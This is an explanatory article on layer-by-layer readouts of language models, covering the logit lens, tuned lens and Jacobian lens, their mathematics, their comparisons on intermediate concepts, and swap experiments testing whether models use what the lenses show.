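# How much of a language model's cognition intermediate-layer readouts capture

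## What a layer-by-layer readout is

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues, one small piece at a time. It computes each prediction in dozens of stages, called layers, and after each layer it holds its intermediate results as long lists of numbers that people can't interpret by looking at them. A layer-by-layer readout tries to translate these numbers into words. For any layer and any place in the text, it ranks words from the model's vocabulary by how well they match the numbers. Researchers call a method that produces such rankings a lens. They use lenses to look for steps that a model works out on the way to an answer but never writes down, and they disagree about how much of the model's computation the rankings show.

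### From text to prediction

The pieces of text are tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of them; GPT-2 (OpenAI, 2019) has 50,257. Common words are usually one token, and rarer words are split into several. Llama-3.1-70B splits "Colosseum" into four, as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) note in *PatchLens*, which presents a browser tool for inspecting models without programming.

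The model first replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers (1,600 of them in the largest GPT-2). Each layer then computes an update from the vectors and adds it:

new vector = old vector + the layer's update

Part of the update comes from attention, which brings in information from the vectors of earlier tokens but not later ones. The rest comes from a small network that works on one token's vector at a time. Because each layer only adds to the vector, the vector at any depth is the sum of the token's starting vector and all the updates so far. This running sum is called the residual stream. Every layer reads from it, and what one layer computes can reach later layers only through it.

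Recording every token's vector after every layer gives a grid with a column for each token and a row for each layer. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, has 34 layers and vectors of 2,560 numbers (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026, *MicroLens*), so a fifty-token prompt fills 1,700 cells with over four million numbers. Reading them one by one would not help. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that nothing in the residual stream singles out the individual coordinates, so a concept may lie along any direction, meaning any particular mixture of all 2,560 numbers. Reading a cell therefore requires a set of directions whose meanings are already known.

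The model comes with such a set, because it has to turn its last vector into a prediction. It first normalises the vector, which means rescaling it to a standard size. Then it multiplies the result by a fixed matrix called the unembedding, usually written W_U, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. A token's score is the dot product of its row with the normalised vector, calculated by multiplying the two entry by entry and adding up the products. The score is high when the vector points the same way as the token's row. Finally, the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

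A toy model with two dimensions and three tokens shows the whole calculation. Its state is (1, 2), and we ignore normalisation for now.

| Token | Its row in W_U | Score | e to the score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | (1, 0) | 1 | 2.72 | 26% |
| France | (0, 1) | 2 | 7.39 | 71% |
| the | (−1, 0) | −1 | 0.37 | 4% |

(The percentages add up to 101 because of rounding.) The ranked list for this state is France, Paris, "the".

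One common kind of normalisation divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries, about 1.58 here. Every score shrinks by the same factor and the probabilities flatten to 32%, 59% and 9%, but their order doesn't change. Real models also apply learned weights to each coordinate, which can change the order. Barez and colleagues nonetheless leave normalisation out of their equations, on the grounds that most of it can be folded into the neighbouring matrices.

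### The logit lens

Nothing prevents a researcher from running this last calculation early. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2020) did so in the post *interpreting GPT*, which introduced the logit lens ("logit" is the technical name for a token's score). The method takes the vector h from a middle layer and computes

softmax(W_U norm(h))

exactly as the model itself does with the final vector. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, put the same thing another way: the logit lens sets the updates of all the remaining layers to zero. It shows what the model would predict if it had to stop there.

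In the toy model, suppose the remaining layers add (2, −1) to the state. The final state is then (3, 1), and the model predicts Paris with a probability of 88%, although a logit lens at the earlier layer ranks France first. Real models produce similar lists. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, the prompt is about where the Eiffel Tower is, and a readout of the layer-20 state at the word "Tower" ranks France first and Paris third. A viewer who saw only the top word would have missed Paris, so the lower entries matter too.

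nostalgebraist worked with the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, and fed it a passage from the abstract of the paper on its successor, GPT-3. The readouts followed a rough course. The earliest layers sometimes gave nonsense. After that came shallow guesses, words of the right part of speech or the right register, and then better ones. The early guesses were often wrong in an intelligible way. After "an aut", the middle of the network favoured "oreceptor" before settling on the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175" it leaned towards "million", and the final prediction was a comma, where the true text had "billion". In most cases the token that the model would finally choose already stood high in the list by the middle layers, even where it was not yet first.

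In a contrasting example from the post, nostalgebraist gave GPT-2 two sentences that both contain the phrase "when people say plasma", and looked at the point just before the second "plasma". The model predicted the word correctly, but the readout ranked it low until the last few layers. Information about the word may already have been in the vector at that position, in a form the lens could not read. It may instead have stayed in the column of the first "plasma" until a late layer copied it over, in which case the lens missed nothing. The readout alone cannot distinguish between these explanations, but a later addition to the post lends the second some support, since the layers above the first "plasma" preserved that word strikingly well.

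nostalgebraist did not oversell the method. The post calls it a "simple (if partial)" way of interpreting GPT and expects the vectors to hold other information that no ranking of tokens would reveal.

### Why an early reading can work, and why it need not

It is a little odd that the readout works at all, because training directly optimizes only the final vector to give good predictions under the unembedding. The vector at layer 20, for example, only has to be useful to later layers.

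The additive structure partly explains why the readout works. A layer that adds nothing leaves the vector unchanged, so directions tend to keep their meaning from one layer to the next unless changing them helps the model. nostalgebraist also cited weight decay, a penalty on large weights that developers usually apply during training. It favours many small changes across layers rather than a single large one. Together, these two factors make it plausible that an intermediate vector already resembles the final one.

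*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, an outside assessment that Anthropic requested of its own research, offers a possible reason why the vector contains readable words other than a guess at the next token. If a problem takes several steps, the result of the first step has to be stored somewhere when the second begins, and the residual stream is the only place for it. For example, when the model reaches "Jordan" in the sentence "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", it retrieves facts about him, including basketball, well before it needs the word. In other texts, the same stored concept leads the model to write "basketball" immediately. If one direction represents the concept in both cases, it will come to align at least partly with the word's row in the unembedding. The reviewer presents this as a best guess, and finds it surprising that the plain unembedding picks up intermediate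 concepts at all.

A model could also do the same computation in a way that makes the lens's readouts worthless. nostalgebraist imagined a network in which each layer first rotates the vector in some arbitrary way. No information would be lost, since later layers could allow for the rotation. In the toy model, rotating the state (1, 2) a quarter-circle clockwise turns it into (2, −1). The logit lens now gives Paris 94%, where before it gave France 71%. This is worse than gibberish because the list looks sensible and its top word has a higher probability than the top word in the correct list.

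The logit lens rests on the assumption that intermediate vectors share a coordinate system with the output vocabulary. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) state this assumption in their survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* and judge that it often holds for the residual stream, but less well in models whose representations rotate a good deal between layers. In practice, the logit lens does poorly in early layers, and in some models in nearly all layers, so researchers have built lenses that first correct the vector for its layer.

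### Present, shown, used

Whether a layer's vector contains a piece of information, whether the readout shows it, and whether the rest of the model uses it are three separate questions. If a middle layer's readout has France at the top, the model still may not be using the idea of France to work out its answer. People new to the method notice this quickly. When Lincroft and colleagues taught the logit lens to thirteen philosophy graduate students, one of them called it "only a partial view", and several asked, unprompted, for a way to test whether the model uses what the lens displays.

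Researchers use other tools to help answer questions that a lens leaves open. A linear probe is a direction that a researcher fits on labelled examples, such as vectors from sentences about France and from sentences about other countries, to detect one property. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second network that learns to rebuild the vector from a few active entries in a large dictionary of directions, which researchers then have to interpret. Probes and SAEs help show what the vector contains, but to find out what the model uses, researchers have to interfere with the model. An ablation removes a direction or component from the vector, and a swap exchanges one concept's component for another's. In both cases, the model then continues running with the changed vector. In the toy model, ablating France turns (1, 2) into (1, 0), and swapping France with Paris turns (1, 2) into (2, 1).

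None of these tools is conclusive. Barez and colleagues point out that a probe can succeed by detecting something that is only correlated with the property, and that a vector can contain information from earlier processing that no later layer uses. Ablation can make the opposite error and miss a concept the model does use. If the answer stays the same after a researcher removes a concept, the model may not have been using that concept, or it may have a second copy elsewhere.

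Zahedi and colleagues found cases in Gemma-3-4B where the three answers differ. They applied the Jacobian lens, one of the corrected lenses, to the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Texas appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it appears in the lens's readouts at "Dallas" and at the final token. Replacing Texas with California at "Dallas" in layer 21 changed the answer from Austin (92% probability) to Sacramento (89%), which is good evidence that the model uses what the readout shows there. In their wider tests on similar questions, the model did not use the state or country at the final token, although the lens could read it there. The two readouts alone would not have shown which one the model used.

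A lens can also miss a word that the model is using. In prompts asking for the French translation of an English word, Zahedi and colleagues replaced the whole vector at that word with the vector for a different word. The model then translated the new word 88% of the time, so the vector held the word's identity and the model relied on it. But at layer 4 the lens ranked the word only about 200th at its own position. The experiment covered one small model and one lens, and the failure depended on the kind of word, since country names were easy to read from the first layer on. Still, a word's absence from the top of a lens's list is weak evidence that the model isn't using it.

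### The partial-view claim

The main recent work on these questions is *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Gurnee and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, which introduced the Jacobian lens. Its central finding is that much of a model's multi-step reasoning relies on a small part of what the residual stream holds, the part that the model could put into words. They add that their lens captures this structure "only approximately and incompletely". They use terms such as "thinking" and "cognition" for the processing between prompt and answer, and take no position on whether a model has experiences.

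Their result is the strongest version so far of a view that goes back to nostalgebraist's post: readouts show a real and causally important part of a model's computation, but not all of it. Swaps and ablations can establish that the visible part matters, but establishing that something is missing requires showing that the model relies on information the readout does not display, as in the translation prompts.

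Coverage is the share of the model's relevant computation that a readout shows. Reliability is how far one can trust that a token in the readout names something the model represents and uses. According to the review that Anthropic requested, the Jacobian lens will fall short on both: "It will miss some concepts, and have various false positives."

A lens can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If it displayed a word only when that word was nearly certain, it would be very reliable but miss most of the computation. Printing the top thousand tokens for every cell would miss far less, but each real concept would appear among hundreds of irrelevant words. Researchers therefore trade reliability against coverage when they choose how long a list to read.

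Coverage is the harder of the two to measure, because someone has to decide which concepts are relevant. This is easy for the Dallas question, since any reasoning that goes through the state must involve Texas, and one can check whether Texas appears. But nobody has a list of the concepts that should appear when a model drafts a legal argument, so a coverage figure means little without the task it was measured on.

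## How the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens correct the readout

The logit lens goes wrong when a middle layer stores concepts in different coordinates from the last one, as with the rotated toy state (2, −1), which it reads as Paris. Suppose that the later layers turn every state a quarter-circle anticlockwise. By the end, (2, −1) has become (1, 2), and the model itself favours France, at 71%. To produce that list at the earlier layer, a lens has to make the same turn before it reads. The turn is a multiplication by a matrix with the rows (0, −1) and (1, 0):

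0 × 2 + (−1) × (−1) = 1

1 × 2 + 0 × (−1) = 2

The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens (J-lens) each multiply a layer's state by a square matrix specific to that layer, then apply the model's own normalisation and unembedding. Researchers train the tuned lens's matrix to predict the model's output. They obtain the J-lens's matrix by measuring how the output responds to small changes in the state. Despite this similarity, the two lenses produce quite different lists of tokens.

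### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues developed the tuned lens in 2023 after finding signs that coordinates shift between layers. They compared how the states' coordinates vary together at different layers of Pythia 12B, an open model. After they excluded two outlier coordinates that dominated the comparison, the patterns grew steadily less alike as the distance between layers increased. In two other models, BLOOM and OPT-125M, the logit lens's top word was often just the input word in more than half the layers.

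Their lens computes

softmax(W_U norm(A h + b))

where A is the matrix for the layer and b is a constant vector. The constant is there because the logit lens treats all remaining updates as zero. If the later layers add roughly the same thing to every state, a lens that leaves it out will read every state slightly wrong.

To choose A and b, Belrose and colleagues minimised the KL divergence between the lens's probabilities and the model's final ones. For a reference distribution p and an approximation q, it is

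KL = sum over all tokens of p × log(p / q)

and it is zero when the two agree. In the earlier toy example, where the logit lens gave France 71% and the model ended up giving Paris 88%, it comes to about 0.85 with natural logarithms. Training starts from the logit lens (A leaves the state unchanged, b is zero) and takes 250 steps, each on about 262,000 tokens, while the model itself stays frozen. A full set of lenses took under an hour on a machine with eight GPUs. The target is the model's own prediction, and not the word that really comes next, so the lens has no incentive to learn things that the model doesn't know.

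The tuned lens consistently predicted text better than the logit lens, and it gave sensible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo, where the logit lens had mostly failed. It also had much less bias, which is a tendency to favour some tokens regardless of the text. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens's average distribution over tokens differed from the model's by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence at most layers. By the same measure, a small Pythia model differs by 0.0068 bits from one about 75 times its size.

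Belrose and colleagues also tested whether their lens relies on the same features as the model. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, they searched for the directions whose removal most changed the lens's output, then removed each one from the model's own state. The sizes of the effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, which is good evidence that the lens bases its predictions on information the model also uses. However, the state may not yet represent the lens's top word, because a lens could predict Paris from a representation of France that the model also uses.

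### The Jacobian lens

A Jacobian is a table of slopes, where the entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output coordinate i changes as input coordinate j rises. In the toy model, raising the first coordinate of (2, −1) by 0.1 moves the final state from (1, 2) to (1, 2.1), so the first column of the Jacobian is (0, 1). Raising the second coordinate by 0.1 moves the final state to (0.9, 2), so the second column is (−1, 0). Together the columns form the quarter-turn matrix, so two small changes to the input are enough to find the correction, without training anything or knowing what the later layers do.

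In a real network the slopes depend on the text and on the position within it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* therefore defines one matrix per layer as an average:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over prompts, positions t, and positions t′ ≥ t

Here h_ℓ,t is the state at layer ℓ and position t, and h_final,t′ is the final state at the same position or a later one. The readout is softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h)), and the logit lens is the special case where J_ℓ leaves the state unchanged. Gurnee and colleagues average the Jacobian to isolate the model's general tendency to say a word, because a Jacobian from a single prompt mixes that tendency with how the concept is used in that prompt.

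The algorithm runs as follows.

1. Sample 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens from text that resembles the model's training data.
2. Run the model on one sequence and keep its state at every layer and position.
3. Pick one coordinate of the final state and add up its values at all positions. Then use backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, to find how this sum responds to each earlier state. One backward pass covers all layers at once.
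4. Average the result over the positions t. This gives one row of the matrix for each layer.
5. Repeat for every other coordinate, and average the finished matrices over all sequences.

Step 3 includes no positions before t, because a state can't influence earlier tokens. It sums the effects on later positions, whereas the formula averages them. If every pair of positions counts equally, the two results differ only by a constant factor, which the normalisation removes. In practice, Gurnee and colleagues measure the effect on the second-to-last layer. Including the last layer sometimes added noise to the readouts, perhaps because that layer mostly makes small adjustments to the next-token probabilities.

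Step 5 takes most of the computation, since a model with vectors of 1,024 numbers needs the equivalent of 1,024 backward passes per sequence. *Anthropic's J-Lens*, an engineering analysis from 2026, measured 22 seconds per sequence for GPT-2 medium on a single modest GPU, or more than six hours for the full thousand sequences. For Inkling, a large open model, the model card *Inkling J-space lens (n=250, all-layer)* lists 526 seconds per sequence on eight H200 GPUs. At that rate, a thousand sequences would take six days.

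Far fewer sequences are enough. In Anthropic's tests, the J-lens beat both older lenses with as few as 10 sequences, and more text brought only modest gains. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* describes a lens for Qwen 3.6 27B fitted on 25 sequences, and one for a model with 397 billion parameters fitted on four, in about an hour. Early layers need more text than late ones. In GPT-2 medium, the estimation error is about four times as large at layer 4 as at layer 20. Because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of sequences, layer 4 needs roughly sixteen times as much text for the same precision. Once the matrix exists, a readout needs only one extra multiplication, which takes about 2% more compute than a logit-lens readout on that model.

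### Why a slope and a best guess differ

The tuned lens is a form of regression that predicts the probable final output from an intermediate layer's state. The Jacobian lens measures how the output would change if that state changed slightly. The two lenses give the same result when later layers only rotate the state, but different results when those layers compute something new.

In the earlier toy model, Paris is the first coordinate and France is the second. Suppose that at some layer, half of all texts produce the state (0, 1) and the other half produce (0, 0). The later layers leave the France coordinate unchanged but add 3 to the Paris coordinate whenever France exceeds 0.5, which is a crude way of looking up a capital. The state (0, 1) therefore becomes (3, 1), and (0, 0) is unchanged.

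A tuned lens can match the model's output perfectly on these texts by using a matrix that sends (0, 1) to (3, 1). It then ranks Paris first, at 88%, for a state that contains no Paris. The J-lens instead averages how the final values respond to small changes in the state. Raising France from 1 to 1.01 raises its final value by 0.01 but leaves Paris at 3, because France was already over the threshold. Raising France from 0 to 0.01 doesn't change Paris either, because France is still below the threshold. The average slope therefore sends (0, 1) to (0, 1), and the J-lens ranks France first, at 58%.

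The reviewer argues in general terms that if a state represents basketball, a regression will include all the associations that later layers usually derive from basketball. An infinitesimal increase in how strongly the state represents basketball doesn't trigger those derivations, so the slope mostly reflects what is in the state now. The slope also holds everything else fixed, including the states at other positions. A regression doesn't, so it may attribute information to a state that will actually arrive from elsewhere in the text.

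Unlike the toy network, real networks have gradual thresholds. When a state is partway up one, a small nudge does change the derived concept. The J-lens should therefore also show some derived concepts too early, but less often.

In the earlier Michael Jordan example, the model retrieves basketball well before it needs the word. A lens based only on the next token is therefore unlikely to connect the state at "Jordan" with basketball, but the J-lens can, because it averages effects over all later positions.

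How much these later positions contribute is less certain. Anthropic tested versions of the J-lens that count only the effect on the present position or only the effects on later positions, and describes the results as fairly consistent across its design choices. But the reviewer concludes from the same tests that versions restricted to the present position beat the logit lens only mildly, and that most of the J-lens's advantage comes from the effects on later positions.

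### The comparison on known intermediate concepts

Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5, using six sets of prompts. The sets cover multi-step factual questions, passages that evoke an unnamed concept, questions in several languages, order-of-operations arithmetic, rhyming verse, and misspelled words. Each prompt requires an intermediate concept that the researchers knew in advance and that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. They applied the lenses at one chosen position in each prompt.

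An intermediate counts as recovered at k if it is among the top k tokens at any layer. Pass@k is the share of intermediates recovered. If three intermediates reach best ranks of 1, 3 and 40, pass@1 is 33%, pass@10 is 67% and pass@100 is 100%. To get a single score, the researchers plot pass@k against the logarithm of k and take the area under the curve, scaled so that a lens that always ranks the intermediate first scores 1. For k from 1 to 100, this example scores about 0.65. Because of the logarithm, moving an intermediate from rank 10 to rank 1 raises the score as much as moving it from rank 100 to rank 10.

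The J-lens performed best on all six sets. Overall, the logit lens came second and the tuned lens last. The J-lens beat the logit lens modestly on factual questions and evoked concepts, and substantially on the other four sets. The tuned lens recovered almost nothing from the evoked concepts or the verse, where the researchers read the state at a full stop or a line break. The likely next token at those positions carries little information about the content.

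One multi-step question asks for the colour of a planet that the prompt only describes. In successive layers, the J-lens shows "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also shows "Mars" and "red", but before about 58% of the model's depth it shows only fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The tuned lens shows "red" from 38% of the depth onwards, and at some layers "Mars" appears further down its list, below candidates for the answer. The researchers chose this example to illustrate the lenses' faults, so it is weaker evidence than the scores, but it fits the regression argument well.

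The tuned lens has a more basic problem in the first third of the network, where nearly all of its better predictions come from its constant b, which is the same for every text. When Gurnee and colleagues removed b, the readouts there became almost identical to the logit lens's, so the matrix was barely correcting any coordinates. This matters for the earlier results because lower bias means a better match to how often the model predicts each token on average, and a constant can achieve much of that without using the state.

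The ranking reverses when the task is to predict the model's next token. The tuned lens is best at every depth, as expected from its training, and the J-lens is worst, behind even the logit lens through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues consider this desirable because they want to see the steps before the answer. The J-lens predicts poorly partly because a proper linear approximation of the final state needs both a slope and a constant, and the J-lens keeps only the slope. But omitting the constant also prevents it from adding output that looks like a reading of the activation but doesn't depend on it.

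Some apparent failures of the J-lens come from testing it on prediction. *J-Lens*, a 2026 post by a self-described beginner, reports a failed replication on GPT-2. The logit lens ranked the model's next token higher than the J-lens did at all 11 layers tested in the small version and at 22 of 23 in the medium one. Anthropic found much the same on its own model, so this result doesn't count against the J-lens as a tool for finding intermediates. It is harder to dismiss the post's finding that the J-lens also did worse at predicting tokens up to five places ahead, where averaging over later positions ought to help. Both models are tiny, though, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2.

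*Anthropic's J-Lens* suggests that the problem in GPT-2 medium is that the strongest directions in the fitted matrix favour grammar and punctuation over content. Adding a multiple of the identity matrix, which in effect blends in some of the logit lens, improved next-token agreement at every layer. At layer 12, agreement was 0.294 with the blend and 0.275 with the logit lens alone.

Anthropic developed the J-lens and also designed the comparison that it won, choosing intermediates that are single tokens, which suits all three lenses. The scoring also doesn't penalise false positives. A lens could show Mars at one layer and irrelevant words at all the others and still get full marks. The scores therefore measure coverage of a few known concepts and are weak evidence of reliability. Because a hit at any layer counts, they may also understate the J-lens's advantage in the earlier layers, as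 the reviewer points out. Anthropic separately tested whether the lenses find directions that the model uses. Swaps along J-lens directions changed the model's answer more often than swaps along the other two lenses' directions.

The reviewer's team wrote its own versions of the tests for Qwen 3.6 27B. The multilingual and misspelling results replicated. The reviewer also counts the evoked concepts as a success despite low scores, because each question accepted only one answer and related words ranked well. The verse and arithmetic results did not replicate, which the reviewer attributes to possible mistakes by the team or to a weaker model. There is fairly good evidence that the logit lens finds many intermediates and the J-lens finds more, but the size of the gap probably depends on the model and the task.

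### When the average slope is also the best linear guess

The argument so far treats slopes and regressions as rivals, but under one condition they coincide. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, build their account of the J-lens on this fact. They define f(h) as the average final state, over the present and later positions, that follows from a state h. The straight-line approximation to f with the smallest average squared error has the slope

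W* = Cov(f(h), h) Cov(h)⁻¹

which is the ordinary regression slope, written for vectors. (Cov stands for covariance, a measure of how quantities vary together.) A result by the statistician Charles Stein says that if h follows a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, the average Jacobian of f equals W* exactly.

The capital-city example shows why the distribution matters. France was always 0 or 1, so no state was near the threshold at 0.5, and the average slope from France to Paris was zero. Suppose France instead follows a bell curve centred on 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the threshold is smoothed into a steep ramp. A few states now fall on the ramp, and its very large slope raises the average to about 2.4. The regression slope is also about 2.4, so both methods send (0, 1) to roughly (2.4, 1) and rank Paris first, and the J-lens no longer has an advantage.

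Yan and colleagues identify two ways in which the real J-lens departs from the best possible readout. One is curvature: no straight line can reproduce a curved function, even with the best slope. The other is the gap between the average Jacobian and W*, which appears when the states aren't Gaussian. They derive an exact formula for this gap. Take the slope of the logarithm of the states' probability density, subtract what it would be for a bell curve, and call the remainder r(h). Then

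W* − average Jacobian = average of (f(h) − mean of f) r(h)ᵀ

If the states are Gaussian, r is zero and the gap disappears. In Qwen3-8B, both errors shrank in layers closer to the output, which would help explain why the J-lens reads late layers better than early ones. The team's total error is less convincing. It adds the squares of the two errors as if they were independent and comparable, but one is an error in the output and the other is an error in a slope.

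Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, object that transformer states are notoriously non-Gaussian, with a few coordinates orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Anthropic's results also suggest this. If the average Jacobian were close to the best linear guess, we would expect it to behave much like the tuned lens, but it doesn't. Some of the difference may come from the targets, because the tuned lens predicts the next token and Yan and colleagues' regression predicts an average of future states. But Gurnee and colleagues also built a lens from average states, using Stein's result as a rough justification, and it sometimes showed the answer too early, as the tuned lens does. The J-lens probably finds intermediate steps partly because the Gaussian condition fails. Many concepts are absent from most texts and clearly present in a few, so their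 distribution is closer to the 0-or-1 example than to a bell curve.

Yan and colleagues' measurements of which positions matter don't depend on this condition. For every pair of positions, they measured how strongly the earlier state affects the later final state. A small fraction of pairs accounted for most of the total effect. In some of these pairs, a state affects the prediction at its own position. Others involved a few positions that influence many later ones or are influenced by many earlier ones. The team then refitted the lens on selected pairs and tested it on Anthropic's six kinds of task. For each prompt, they counted the combinations of layer and position where an intermediate concept ranked in the top ten. They also counted the consecutive layers, going back from the output, where the top word was already the correct next token.

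| Pairs used to fit the lens | Cells showing the concept | Layers showing the next token |
|---|---|---|
| All | 18.7 | 0.94 |
| Strongest 20% | 22.1 | 1.00 |
| Strongest 1% | 16.5 | 0.98 |
| Same position only | 17.1 | 1.00 |
| Different positions only | 15.0 | 0.63 |

Dropping the weakest 80% of pairs helped, so much of the standard average may be noise. The last two rows show that same-position effects alone recover most of what the full lens shows in this model, which suggests that later positions matter less than the reviewer thinks. The scores aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's because this metric gives a higher score when a concept stays visible in many cells, while pass@k requires it to appear only once.

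### What the averaging removes

An average of Jacobians may not resemble any of the individual Jacobians. If later layers rotate a concept's representation 90 degrees anticlockwise in half of all texts and 90 degrees clockwise in the other half, the two Jacobians average to zero. The Jacobian lens then misses the concept, even though it affects the output in every text.

Ostrow and colleagues turned this observation into a theory of what the lens favours. For a direction v in the state, the strength with which it survives the averaging is a product of three factors:

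size of J_ℓ v = magnitude × lag coherence × context coherence

Magnitude is the average size of the effect that a nudge along v has on the final states. Lag coherence is high if the effect is similar at each later position, as it would be for a document's topic, and low if it changes from word to word, as it would for parts of speech. Context coherence is high if the model treats the direction the same way in different texts. In four open models, the directions the J-lens weights most heavily scored higher on all three factors than random directions did. Given the formula, the lens should do poorly on fast-changing grammatical information and on anything whose role depends heavily on context, even when that information is important to the answer.

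The noise in early layers also comes partly from errors that accumulate in the J-lens's backward pass. Gurnee and colleagues found the J-lens largely uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the network, but *R-lens* (2026) presents evidence that the states there do contain something a lens can put into words. It follows the J-lens's method but treats some quantities in the backward pass as constants, such as the number that each normalisation divides by, so that errors accumulate less. At the word "Jordan", its lens showed "basketball" at layer 4, whereas the J-lens first showed it at layer 20. At "Verona", it ranked "Italy" first around layer 5, where the J-lens had it below rank 1,000.

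The modified lens had no advantage on the smallest models but did better on all the larger ones, with the biggest gain on the largest, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Its matrix no longer consists of true slopes, so it no longer measures the effect of a small change as the J-lens does. But it found correct concepts in layers where the J-lens showed mostly noise, so at least some of the J-lens's noise in early layers comes from the method.

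## Unspoken intermediate steps and tests of whether the model uses them

To complete the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the animal as a spider and then recall how many legs spiders have. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues gave this prompt to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, and the model answered 8. *J-Space* (2026), an explainer that applies the lens to Gemma-3-4B, reports the same intermediate step for a similar prompt. "Spiders" appeared at layer 21 of 34 and ranked first from layers 22 to 24, before words for body parts, such as "legs" and "claws", replaced it. The logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26.

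A readout alone can't show that the model uses "spider" to reach the answer 8, so researchers replace the model's internal representation of "spider" with that of another concept and check whether the answer changes to match.

### How a swap works

The J-lens gives every token a direction at each layer, called its J-lens vector, which is the token's row in the matrix W_U J_ℓ. Ignoring normalisation, the token's score in the readout is the dot product of this vector with the state.

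A swap needs two of these vectors, one for the source concept (spider) and one for the target (ant). It replaces the state h with

h + V(σ(c) − c), where c = V⁺h

and the calculation has four steps.

1. Put the two vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix V.
2. Multiply h by V⁺, the pseudoinverse of V. The result, c, is a pair of numbers: the amounts of spider and ant that together come closest to reproducing h.
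3. Exchange the two numbers. This is what σ does.
4. Subtract the old pair from the new one, multiply by V to turn the difference back into a vector, and add it to h.

Suppose that the spider vector is (1, 0, 0), the ant vector is (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the state is (2, 0, 5), where the third coordinate stands for everything else the model represents. The dot products are 2 for spider and 1.2 for ant, so a readout would show some "ant" even though the state contains only spider, because the two vectors overlap. The pseudoinverse corrects for this and gives c = (2, 0). Swapping the two coefficients gives (0, 2), a change of (−2, 2). Multiplying this change by V gives (−0.8, 1.6, 0), and adding that to the state gives (1.2, 1.6, 5), which is two units of ant with the third coordinate unchanged.

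The size of the change depends on the gap between the two amounts. If a state contains almost no spider and almost no ant, the swap does almost nothing.

Gurnee and colleagues make the swap at every token position and over a band of layers, because later layers can undo a change made only once. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, observed this in Ouro-2.6B, a model that runs the same 48 layers four times. They swapped one concept for another during the second pass only. In the trials that failed, the answer implied by the new concept had a median rank of 7 at the end of that pass but 44 by the end of the fourth, when the original answer ranked first again. The later passes had recomputed the original concept from the prompt. The swap succeeded in 21% of trials when made during the second pass alone, and in 38% when made during the second, third and fourth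 passes. A failed swap is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use a concept.

### What changes after a swap

Swapping spider for ant changed Sonnet 4.5's top answer from 8 to 6.

Another test used rhyme. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," the model continued with "Prepared to face the coming fight." The lens already showed "fight" before the model had written any of the second line. When the vector for "fight" was replaced with the vector for "light", the line ended in "morning light". The word "light" is expected, since its vector is built to make that word more likely. The change from "coming" to "morning" is more informative, because it suggests that the model had already selected its rhyme and was selecting earlier words to lead up to it. This is a single couplet, presented as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often the swap works.

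In a third example, the prompt listed past choices between A and B, ending in A, and told the model that the last outcome had made it happy or sad. The model had to consider whether to repeat its choice or switch, and reply with one letter. At the end of the prompt, the lens showed words such as "repeat" in the happy version and "switch" in the sad one. The prompt mentioned both strategies, so copying from it wouldn't explain the difference. Exchanging the strategies between the two versions reversed the model's choice in both.

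The intermediate step can be in a different language from the answer. When asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the model answers with the Chinese word for "big", and the lens shows the English words "big" and "bigger" in the intermediate layers. When the researchers replaced these English words with "long" and "longer", the model answered with the Chinese word for "long".

Gurnee and colleagues measured how often swaps succeed using 50 factual questions that each require two steps, like the one about the spider. For each question, they replaced the true intermediate with a random one from the same category and counted the swap as successful if the answer implied by the replacement became the model's top prediction. Swaps succeeded in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5, the smallest of three Claude models, and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Such exact changes would almost never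 happen by chance, since each model has a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens.

### Three steps in order

The clearest case of several intermediate steps in a row is the arithmetic prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which Opus 4.5 correctly answers with 49. Solving it step by step gives 21, then 42, then 49, and the J-lens shows the three numbers in that order. At the final token, 21 ranks first in the readout at about 71% of the model's depth, 42 about eight percentage points later, and 49 only in the last few layers.

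The researchers then checked where each step takes place without using the lens, and the results agreed with the lens readings. They averaged the model's states over many prompts in which the first sum was 21, did the same for many prompts in which it was some other number, and added the difference between the two averages to the state at a single layer. This changed the answer at around 71% of the depth, but not earlier or later. The same procedure worked for 42 at around 79%, and for 49 only in the last few layers.

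Swaps on Sonnet 4.5 show that the model carries out further arithmetic on these numbers:

| Swap | Calculation it implies | New top answer |
|---|---|---|
| 21 → 63 | 63 × 2 + 7 | 133 |
| 42 → 63 | 63 + 7 | 70 |
| doubled → tripled | 21 × 3 + 7 | 70 |

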